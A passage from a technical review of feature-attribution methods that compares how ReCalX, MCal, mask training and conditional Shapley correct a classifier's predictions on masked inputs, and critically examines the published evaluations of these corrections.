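Mask training, conditional replacement, ReCalX and MCal all change a classifier's masked predictions, but even perfect versions of them would return different numbers because they have different targets. Explaining the outputs as they are also implies a target, the raw output. The score error $A\varepsilon$ depends on which corrected prediction $f^*_S(x)$ one subtracts, so a method can have no error under one target and a large error under another.

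### Five targets for one scan

Take a brain scan with half of its patches blacked out. The classifier returns a tumour probability of 0.9 on the complete scan and 0.3 on the masked one. Suppose an archive holds 200 scans that get 0.3 under this mask, in two groups:

- 100 scans, including this one, have exactly the same visible half. Of these patients, 80 have a tumour. On the complete scans, the classifier returns 0.9 for 75 of them and 0.1 for the other 25, an average of 0.7.
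- 100 scans have a different visible half but happen to get the same logits. Of these patients, 40 have a tumour.

| Target | Definition | Tumour probability | Question that the scores answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | $f_S(x)$ | 0.30 | How does blacking out a patch change the classifier's output? |
| Labels given the output (ReCalX) | $P(Y \mid f_S(X) = f_S(x))$ | 0.60 | How does a patch change the tumour risk that goes with the classifier's output? |
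| Labels given the kept features (mask training) | $P(Y \mid X_S = x_S)$ | 0.80 | How does seeing a patch change the tumour risk? |
| Average output given the kept features (conditional Shapley) | $\mathbb{E}(f(X) \mid X_S = x_S)$ | 0.70 | How does seeing a patch change the output one should expect on the complete scan? |
| Clean decision (MCal) | Top class of $f(x)$ | 1 | How does a patch help to predict the classifier's decision on the complete scan? |

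The choice changes the leave-one-out score of the black half, treated as a single feature. Suppose that 0.9 is also the true tumour risk, both for this complete scan and for all complete scans that get 0.9. The black half then scores 0.6 with the raw output, 0.3 with the labels given the output, 0.1 with the labels given the kept features, 0.2 with the average output and 0 with the clean decision. The first score implies that the black half is a major part of the evidence for a tumour, whereas the third implies that it adds little to what the visible half already shows.

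A radiologist who wants to know where the evidence lies needs to know how likely each label is given the kept features. Some evidence suggests that people who use predictions in their work want this kind of information. *Sibyl* (2021) studied screeners who used a risk model and found that most cared about accurate information on the case at hand, which it contrasts with fidelity, or how well an explanation describes the model. But much of its evidence concerns the wording and format of the explanations, so it doesn't show that the screeners would have chosen one target over another.

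Targets that use the true labels can hide a fault in the classifier. Suppose half of all scans show a tumour, and the classifier's outputs average 0.5. One hospital's scanner prints a mark in the corner of its scans. The classifier has learned to treat this mark as a sign of a tumour, and it returns 0.9 on every complete scan with the mark. Only half of the marked scans show a tumour, so the tumour risk is 0.5 whether only the mark is visible or nothing is. The mark therefore gets no credit under either of the label-based targets. Conditional Shapley scores reveal the fault because the classifier's average output rises from 0.5 across all scans to 0.9 across marked scans.

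Taken literally, the clean decision is an odd target because it is the same for every kept set. A classifier that always matched it would return "tumour" for this scan whatever the mask covered, so every Shapley, LIME and leave-one-out score would be zero. Its output would also depend on the masked features, which Covert and colleagues rule out.

MCal avoids this problem because its map receives only the masked logits. Its scores are useful only because this limit keeps the map from reaching its target. At best, the map returns the share of scans with those logits that the classifier labels "tumour" when they are complete. If the classifier gives that label to 75 complete scans in the first group and 35 in the second, the share is 110 out of 200, or 0.55.

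### How the targets are related

With a fixed stand-in such as black, the masked output depends only on the kept features. The labels given the output are therefore an average of the labels given the kept features, taken over all inputs that get the same output:

$$P(Y \mid f_S(X)) = \mathbb{E}\bigl(P(Y \mid X_S) \mid f_S(X)\bigr).$$

In the example, 0.60 is the average of 0.80 and 0.40. Retraining could enable the classifier to distinguish the two groups. ReCalX and MCal can't distinguish them, however much data is used for fitting, because the groups' masked logits are identical.

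The gap between 0.80 and 0.70 has a different source, which is the classifier's errors on complete scans. Conditional replacement carries those errors over.

Covert and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the average output. They treat the classifier's outputs as probabilities and require its predictions on masked and complete inputs to jointly obey the laws of probability. They prove that, for a given data distribution, only the conditional average meets this requirement. In the earlier flu example, the prediction from fever alone must therefore be 0.55. A prediction of 0.65 would match the true frequency of flu but contradict the classifier's predictions on full records.

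Calibration doesn't guarantee this kind of consistency. Suppose a classifier predicts flu well from full records but returns the overall flu rate whenever any feature is masked. It can be perfectly calibrated for every kept set, even though its prediction from fever alone is not the average of its predictions for patients with a fever.

But consistency doesn't make the predictions correct either, as Covert and colleagues point out. Replacing features with zeros is also consistent, though only with an imaginary data distribution in which those features are always zero. They add that other ways of removing features may be better for users who want to know how the model computes its predictions. The theorem therefore supports the conditional average for someone who reads the outputs as probabilities about real cases, but an engineer who treats the classifier as a function has no reason to accept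 its premise.

### Calibration and unchanged class frequencies can conflict

ReCalX and MCal have different targets and different measures of success. ReCalX is evaluated by KL calibration error and MCal by missingness bias, and it isn't always possible to bring both to zero.

Suppose four classes have frequencies of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the classifier predicts them with the same frequencies on complete inputs. Now mask everything, so that all inputs look the same. The best possible predictor returns the class frequencies as its probabilities, which makes the first class the top class every time. Its missingness bias is

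$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl((1, 0, 0, 0) \,\|\, (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1)\bigr) = \ln\frac{1}{0.4} \approx 0.92.$$

This is several times the bias of any uncorrected classifier in Sridhar and colleagues' comparison. Another predictor could draw a class at random in the same proportions and give it a probability of 0.7, with 0.1 for each of the others. Its bias is zero because each class gets the highest probability as often as it should.

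| Predictor with everything masked | Accuracy | Average cross-entropy | KL calibration error | Missingness bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the class frequencies | 40% | 1.28 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Draws a class at random | 30% | 1.72 | 0.44 | 0 |

Neither predictor uses any information about the individual input, but the first is not overconfident. The random predictor could reduce its calibration error to about 0.11 by flattening its probabilities until the drawn class was only slightly more probable than the others. A predictor can therefore remove all of the bias with a moderate loss of calibration, but perfect calibration here forces a large bias.

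Minimizing MCal's training loss also leads to the first predictor. When everything is masked, all inputs have the same logits, so the map returns the same probabilities for all of them. The cross-entropy is smallest when each probability equals the share of complete inputs that the classifier assigns to that class. A perfectly fitted MCal map would therefore have a bias of 0.92 on fully masked inputs.

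Sridhar and colleagues didn't test fully masked inputs. Their masking levels stopped at 15/16 for images and 9/10 for text and tables. But every Shapley calculation starts from the fully masked input. An explainer that used the map from the nearest level, as they recommend, would apply the 15/16 map to an entirely black image.

The conflict can arise well before everything is masked. Suppose 10% of scans show a tumour, and a mask hides so much of each scan that the visible part never raises the probability of a tumour above one half. A calibrated classifier then labels every masked scan "healthy". If it labelled 10% of the complete scans "tumour", its missingness bias is $\ln(1/0.9)$, or about 0.11. That is close to the bias of several uncorrected classifiers in Sridhar and colleagues' comparison. The size of the bias alone therefore can't show whether black patches distorted a classifier's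 predictions or the predictions changed appropriately because evidence was hidden. The brain scans provide better evidence of a fault, because the predictions shifted towards "healthy" while the tumours were still visible.

Sridhar and colleagues justify their measure by saying that many attribution methods assume masking is neutral and only simulates removing information. The four-class example shows that class counts can change even if that assumption holds. If the predictions are calibrated, removing information leaves the average probability of each class unchanged, but it can change which class has the highest probability. Comparing average probabilities before and after masking would therefore remove the conflict. It would still give a perfect score to a predictor that returned the class frequencies for every input at every masking level, so one would also need to check accuracy or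 cross-entropy.

The same point affects the comparison between MCal and retraining. A classifier retrained on masked inputs learns the labels given the kept features, and under heavy masking it should favour common classes, so some of its remaining missingness bias may be correct behaviour. Sridhar and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between their training loss and their bias measure may help explain why neither method always performs better. They leave directly minimising a smooth version of the bias to future work. Used alone, such a loss could reward a predictor for getting the class counts right while ignoring the input.

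### Whether the corrected model is still the same model

If a correction changes the classifier enough, the attribution scores may describe a model that nobody uses. As a minimal test, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) requires the extended model to agree with the original when no features are masked. Raw outputs pass this test, and so does the conditional average, because there are then no masked features to average over.

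ReCalX generally fails this test because its first bin covers masking levels from 0 to 0.1, which includes complete inputs. A temperature of 1.5 in that bin would turn an output of 0.9 into 0.81. Exempting complete inputs from the correction would keep that output at 0.9 but add 0.09 to every leave-one-out score. MCal's map for masking level 0 should keep the top class but can change the probabilities a lot.

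In their workshop paper, Decker and colleagues argue that ReCalX doesn't change the behaviour they want to explain, because temperature scaling preserves the predicted class. But attribution scores depend on differences between probabilities, which temperature scaling changes. Suppose restoring one patch raises the tumour logit from 1 to 2, and restoring another raises it from 3 to 4. The probability rises by 0.15 in the first case and 0.03 in the second. With a temperature of 2, the increases become 0.11 and 0.06. The predicted class is "tumour" throughout, but the first increase is now less than twice the second instead of about five times as large.

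Decker and colleagues are more careful in the full paper, where they warn that arbitrary changes to the outputs might distort the model's behaviour and require a correction to preserve the information in the outputs about the label. A defender of ReCalX could add that explaining logits instead of probabilities also changes the relative sizes of these differences (both increases are 1 on the logit scale), and nobody concludes that the model has changed. This is a good defence of a single temperature, but it is weaker for ReCalX, which changes the scale as the explainer masks more features, so part of a score can come from that change.

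MCal departs further from the original because it can change the top class on a masked input. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that it fundamentally alters the classifier, and describe the altered version as the one that goes into use. They check that its accuracy stays high, but two classifiers that are each right on 90% of scans can still disagree on up to 20% of them.

The best defense of MCal is that doctors act on the prediction for the complete scan, never on the top class of a half-black one. An explanation should therefore connect the visible patches to the prediction for the complete scan, and MCal fits its map to do this. The map is also limited to differences already present in the original classifier's logits.

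But MCal can also reverse the direction of an effect. Suppose the scans that the classifier labels "tumour" when complete get lower tumour logits than other scans at some masking level. The best map then multiplies the logit by a negative number. A patch that lowers the original tumour logit now raises the corrected one, so it gets positive credit for an effect that the classifier doesn't have. The corrected output still meets Decker and colleagues' condition, because the multiplication is invertible. ReCalX can't cause this reversal within a bin in a two-class problem, because its temperatures are positive. Users of MCal can check for reversals by inspecting the fitted matrix $W$.

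Hase and colleagues object more generally to calling raw masked outputs errors. They argue that a classifier trained on masked inputs would be a different model, so there is no answer to what the existing classifier would have predicted with such training. They favor training on masks because of what people expect an explanation to convey. Recalibration only partly meets that expectation, because the logits on unfamiliar masked inputs still depend on the random seed and ReCalX only rescales them.

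The case for correction is stronger if "the model" means its behaviour in normal use. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) argues that an explanation should be faithful to the model's mechanism but also reflect how the model behaves under normal conditions, without artefacts from nonsensical inputs. Kumar and colleagues likewise treat two functions as effectively the same model if they agree on all realistic inputs. By this standard, a correction that changes only the outputs on half-black scans does not change the model. An auditor of the classifier could object that this standard assumes its conclusion, because it rules out the disputed outputs as irrelevant before anyone has examined them.

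Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid the dispute by explaining the same model they would deploy. They object to tests that retrain a model after masking its important words, because the results may not apply to the deployed model. They fine-tune a language model once, leaving half of each training batch intact. In each text in the other half, they mask a share of the words drawn uniformly between 0 and 100%. They then compare the network's internal activations on masked test texts with those on masked validation texts. This comparison can show that masked inputs are out of distribution for the network, but it can't prove that they are in distribution. Recalibration wouldn't change the result, because it doesn't alter the activations.

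A hospital could do the same with ReCalX or MCal by using the corrected classifier for its patients as well as its explanations. Doctors would then receive the corrected probabilities for complete scans. These should be better calibrated than the originals with ReCalX, but could be far too confident with MCal.

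## Whether corrected predictions give better explanations

Recalibration changes the probabilities used in an explanation, but it is harder to tell whether the resulting scores are better, because nobody knows the correct scores for a real classifier on real data. Tan (2025), in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, lists this lack of ground truth among the flaws that affect almost all explanation methods, along with off-distribution inputs and the choice of stand-in. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests.

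| Test | Procedure | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Mask features one by one, starting with the highest score, and record the predicted class's probability | The output falls quickly without the high-scoring features |
| Insertion | Start with everything masked and restore features in the same order | The output recovers quickly with them |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the top $k$ features | They preserve the output without the others |
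| Comprehensiveness | Mask only the top $k$ features | The others can't preserve the output |
| Remove-and-retrain | Drop the top features from the data and train a new classifier | The dropped features carried information that the others can't replace |
| Sensitivity | Add slight noise to the input and explain it again | The scores are stable |
| Localisation | Measure the share of positive credit inside a box around the labelled object | The credit falls on the object |
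| Human alignment | Correlate the scores with records of where people look | The scores resemble human attention |

### Tests that use masked predictions

Deletion, insertion, sufficiency and comprehensiveness all use masked predictions, so a classifier's errors on masked inputs affect the test as well as the explanation. If $T$ is the set of the $k$ features with the highest scores,

$$\text{sufficiency} = f_D(x) - f_T(x), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f_D(x) - f_{D \setminus T}(x).$$

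A good explanation should have low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. When $k = 1$, the comprehensiveness of a feature is its leave-one-out score. Leave-one-out scores from the raw outputs therefore always get the best possible comprehensiveness in this case when evaluated with the same classifier, however distorted those outputs are.

The earlier example with three features shows that evaluation results can depend heavily on the predictions used to compute them. The original classifier was overconfident when it received only one feature, which moved feature 1 ahead of feature 2 in the Shapley ranking. The table gives the sufficiency of the top feature in each ranking.

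| Ranking computed from | Top feature | Evaluated with original predictions | Evaluated with corrected predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original predictions | 1 | 0.043 | 0.302 |
| Corrected predictions | 2 | 0.424 | 0.424 |

The correction appears to make the explanation much worse mainly because the predictions used for evaluation also change. When each ranking is evaluated with its own set of predictions, the comparison is 0.043 against 0.424. Switching the evaluation predictions accounts for 0.259 of that 0.381 gap, and the new ranking accounts for the other 0.122.

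Comprehensiveness gives the opposite result. With either set of predictions, masking feature 2 lowers the output by 0.302 and masking feature 1 lowers it by 0.043. The two tests give opposite results even when every prediction is correct, because feature 2 has a large effect in combination with other features but none on its own.

### MCal's results on brain scans

Sridhar and colleagues used LIME and SHAP to explain their brain tumour classifier with and without MCal. They report that MCal lowered sufficiency for both methods, and conclude that the calibrated classifier has more accurate importance scores. MCal also lowered comprehensiveness, which they call sensitivity, and they treat this drop as a sign that the classifier has become more robust. For these results, they used one dataset and a single map instead of the separate maps they recommend.

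The fall in comprehensiveness is hard to reconcile with the claim that explanations improve. By the paper's definition, a higher value means that the features were critical to the prediction, so a better ranking should raise it. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness would both fall if MCal simply kept masked predictions closer to the clean ones. Suppose the original classifier gives "tumour" a probability of 0.9 on the full scan, 0.5 with only the top patches and 0.4 without them. Its sufficiency is 0.4 and its comprehensiveness is 0.5. If the corrected classifier returns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on the same three inputs, the values fall to 0.1 and 0.3, although the ranking of the patches is the same.

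Sridhar and colleagues don't say explicitly which classifier they used to evaluate each explanation. They say LIME and SHAP perform better "on" calibrated classifiers, which suggests that each classifier evaluated its own explanations. If so, MCal should improve sufficiency even for a random ranking, because it is trained to recover the clean prediction from masked inputs, which is nearly the same as training for low sufficiency. To isolate the effect on the explanations, one would evaluate both rankings with both classifiers, as in the table above, and subtract the result for a random ranking.

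Sridhar and colleagues also show individual examples. After calibration, LIME gave less credit to patches near the border of the scans, where tumours are less likely. They also applied MCal to GPT-4o-mini, a language model available through an API, on an exam question with four drugs as answer options. The word "hematuria" (blood in the urine) gained importance and the anatomical term "suprapubic" lost some. Hematuria is a typical sign of poisoning by cyclophosphamide, one of the four drugs, so the change is medically plausible. They add that experts would have to check it and that the explanations need further tests of faithfulness. A plausible shift on one selected question is weak evidence about faithfulness, because a language model can reach its answer through the less relevant word.

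### Removing features and retraining

Sara Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed remove-and-retrain in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to avoid evaluating a classifier on inputs unlike its training data. The method removes the top-ranked features from both the training and test data, trains a new classifier on the remaining features and measures how much worse it performs. The new classifier has been trained on similarly reduced inputs, so a fall in performance reflects missing information.

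However, the test measures the information in the data and not what the original classifier relies on. Let $R$ be the removed features and $S$ the rest. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the lowest achievable cross-entropy rises by

$$H(Y \mid X_S) - H(Y \mid X) = I(X_R; Y \mid X_S),$$

which is the information about the label that the removed features add to the others. The original classifier $f$ doesn't appear in this formula. It affects the result only through the ranking.

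In the earlier record with two identical thermometer readings, a faithful explanation gives the top rank to the reading that the classifier uses. But removing that reading doesn't hurt performance after retraining, because the new classifier can use the other one. A ranking that puts the cough first would do better on the test, even if the original classifier hardly uses the cough. Explanations that expose a fault, such as reliance on a scanner's mark, also do badly on the test. A faithful explanation gives the mark a high score, but removing it doesn't hurt the retrained classifier's performance.

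Another problem with images is that each has its own mask, which can reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analysed this leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Their alternative, ROAD, replaces each removed pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, which makes the mask harder to detect. ROAD also skips retraining, which saves most of the computation but brings back the original difficulty, because the classifier never trained on the altered images. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain*, keep the retraining but object to removing individual pixels, because the result then depends on the coordinates used to describe the image.

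Decker and colleagues ran remove-and-retrain on tabular data. They dropped the same columns from every record, so the choice of columns couldn't reveal a record's label. They ranked features by averaging Shapley scores over 1,000 records and retrained with three random seeds. On the electricity data, removing the ReCalX ranking's top three features raised the loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the original ranking. They report that the ReCalX ranking led to a larger loss wherever the two rankings differed, for both types of network on four datasets. They found similar results on six more datasets and with LIME.

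This is the best evidence that recalibration helps identify features with useful information about the label. The test doesn't use masked predictions from either version of the classifier, and averaging over 1,000 records removes much of the sampling noise. The result also fits the theorem that calibration error keeps a feature's predictive power from reflecting all the information it carries about the label. It doesn't test the theorem directly, because the theorem concerns the predictive power of a set of features, while the experiment averaged local Shapley scores.

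The published evaluation compares ReCalX only with no correction, so it doesn't show whether a single temperature for all masking levels would have done as well. Also, a ranking that finds predictive features more reliably can still describe the classifier less accurately, as in the thermometer example.

### Stability under small changes

People distrust explanations that change completely when the input barely changes. Decker and colleagues measured this sensitivity on 200 ImageNet images for four classifiers and three explanation methods. They added slight noise to each image several times, explained it again each time, and recorded the average or largest change in the scores. The table gives the maximum sensitivity before and after ReCalX when zeros replace the masked parts of the image.

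| Classifier | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.914 → 1.595 | 2.873 → 2.143 | 1.247 → 1.025 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.649 → 1.101 | 2.649 → 1.535 | 0.777 → 0.776 |
| ViT | 2.339 → 1.571 | 2.309 → 2.028 | 1.467 → 1.126 |
| SigLIP | 1.737 → 1.093 | 2.729 → 1.787 | 1.606 → 1.033 |

Every figure fell, as did every figure for average sensitivity and for blur. The size of the drop varied a lot. For Kernel SHAP, maximum sensitivity fell by 12% to 42% with zeros but by only 7% to 19% with blur. A larger improvement in calibration also didn't always come with a larger drop in sensitivity. With zeros, ReCalX removed 97% of the ViT's maximum calibration error and 85% of SigLIP's, but Kernel SHAP's maximum sensitivity fell by 12% for the ViT and 35% for SigLIP.

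The feature-ablation results need checking. Without correction, maximum sensitivity is the same with zeros as with blur for ResNet50 (1.247), DenseNet121 (0.777) and SigLIP (1.606). Zeros and blur produce different masked images, so agreement to three decimal places in three classifiers looks like a copying error.

The sensitivities may also be lower because ReCalX made the scores smaller. Flatter probabilities differ less, so the scores and their changes can shrink together. Dividing the change by the size of the original scores would correct for this, but Decker and colleagues don't mention such a division in the main text. They cite Quantus, a library for evaluating explanations, for the sensitivity metrics. Normalising the scores is optional in Quantus, and its documentation lists the default as off in one place and on in another. In their workshop paper, they computed explanations with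 Captum, a library whose sensitivity measure divides by the size of the original scores.

The sensitivity figures suggest that the measure is normalised. Two unrelated lists of scores with the same Euclidean length differ by $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, times that length. With zeros and no correction, Kernel SHAP's average sensitivity is between 1.40 and 1.47 for all four classifiers. If the measure is normalised, the scores for an image and its noisy copy were practically unrelated. Much of that difference could be sampling noise, since Kernel SHAP draws random masks and can give different scores for the same image. Explaining each unaltered image twice would show how much. Sampling noise can't fully explain the improvement, because feature ablation draws no random masks and its sensitivity also fell in every case.

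Even a normalised measure can improve when the ranking of patches doesn't change. Suppose several patches each have a small effect on the logit for a class. Their leave-one-out scores are then roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability on the full image. If noise lowers the logit from 4 to 3, this factor rises from 0.018 to 0.045, so every score becomes 2.6 times as large and the normalised sensitivity is about 1.6. With a temperature of 2, the scaled logit falls from 2 to 1.5, so every score becomes 1.4 times as large and the sensitivity is about 0.4. The patches keep the same order in both cases. A rank correlation between the scores with and without noise would avoid this effect.

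Stability is also weak evidence of correctness. The useless classifier that returns 0.3 for everyone has a sensitivity of zero on Captum's measure, which is the best possible result.

### Object locations and human attention

In their workshop paper, Decker and colleagues compared explanations with object bounding boxes and with records of human attention. Each test used 200 ImageNet images and replaced masked inputs with zeros. They measured human alignment as the rank correlation between the attribution scores and the attention records.

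| Classifier | Method | Human alignment | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Shapley | 0.164 → 0.240 | 0.3619 → 0.3816 |
| DenseNet | LIME | 0.193 → 0.210 | 0.3328 → 0.3415 |
| ViT | Shapley | 0.126 → 0.172 | 0.3345 → 0.3485 |
| ViT | LIME | 0.157 → 0.168 | 0.3125 → 0.3156 |
| SigLIP | Shapley | 0.196 → 0.221 | 0.4548 → 0.4788 |
| SigLIP | LIME | 0.204 → 0.211 | 0.4125 → 0.4174 |

All twelve figures rose, but most of the gains are small. If the correlations vary between images with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 200 images has a standard error of about 0.014, which is larger than the gain for LIME on the ViT or SigLIP. Using the same images before and after the correction would make the comparison more precise. The localisation figures also need a baseline, because a map that spread attribution evenly over the image would get a score equal to the fraction of the image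 inside the box.

The correction improves Shapley values more than LIME. On all three classifiers, LIME agreed better with human attention before the correction, and Shapley values agreed better afterwards. One would expect this if miscalibration had distorted the Shapley scores, since they give a lot of weight to heavily masked images, where these classifiers are worst calibrated.

Sampling noise is another possible explanation. Random noise in the scores lowers their correlation with any other measure, and noise with the same variance as the signal would reduce a correlation of 0.240 to about 0.170, close to DenseNet's uncorrected 0.164. By flattening the outputs on heavily masked images, ReCalX may have reduced the noise in the Shapley estimates without making their long-run averages more accurate. Repeating the experiment with many more masks would separate the effect of lower noise from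 that of more accurate averages.

Decker and colleagues describe both measures as proxies for whether an explanation highlights informative features. They are reasonable proxies when the classifier uses the object. But a classifier can recognise a freight car partly by its surroundings, and a faithful explanation should then assign importance to the background. That explanation would do worse on both measures than one that wrongly left out the background. The full ReCalX paper also shows four images on which the corrected scores are more concentrated on the object, but Decker and colleagues chose these images because the explanations had changed substantially.

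### What a decisive test would need

With synthetic data, one can calculate the correct scores and measure how close each method comes to them. The choice of target discussed in the previous section still matters, so one has to fix the target before running the test.

In the flu example from the discussion of conditional replacement, the classifier is right about patients with a cough (0.8 with a fever, 0.6 without). It returns 0.3 for all patients without a cough, but the true frequencies are 0.5 with a fever and 0.1 without. The table explains its prediction for a patient with both symptoms, with masked symptoms set to "absent". It lists the exact Shapley scores under three targets, then the scores from each method with unlimited data for fitting.

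| Masked predictions | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Target: labels given the kept features | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| Target: average output given the kept features | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| Target: labels given the output | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| Raw outputs | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| ReCalX | 0.082 | 0.218 |
| MCal, one map per level | −0.083 | 0.583 |

ReCalX's predictions are closer than the raw outputs to all three targets. They still do not match ReCalX's own target, the labels given the output, because it applies the same temperature to records that keep only the fever and records that keep only the cough. The best single temperature for the two groups together is about 2.3.

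MCal moves away from all three because it learns to predict the classifier's decision, which here depends only on the cough. The fever even gets a negative score. When only the fever is visible, the masked record looks the same as one with no cough and a masked fever. The classifier never predicts flu for patients without a cough, so the shared map lowers the probability for both records.

Every row ranks cough above fever, so a test that compared only rankings would show no difference between the methods. The example is also too simple to predict how the methods compare on real classifiers, because it uses a hand-made classifier with two features, and a trained network's errors could have a very different pattern.

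A useful version would train ordinary networks on synthetic tables with about ten features, some of them redundant and some interacting. With ten features, there are only 1,024 possible subsets to leave unmasked, so one can calculate every score exactly, without sampling noise. Some of the classifiers should have known faults, such as reliance on an uninformative feature, to show whether a correction hides them. The comparison should include a single temperature fitted on masked inputs, to show whether adapting to the masking level matters. Researchers outside the two groups should run it, since all the ReCalX and MCal results above come from the methods' developers.

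Two existing benchmarks provide suitable data. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) provides synthetic tables for which one can compute the conditional averages used in Shapley values. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) contains images of artificial birds built from separate parts, so one can render a bird without its beak instead of covering the beak with a black patch. Sridhar and colleagues cite both as benchmarks related to missingness bias, and suggest extending their experiments to more explanation methods and measures.
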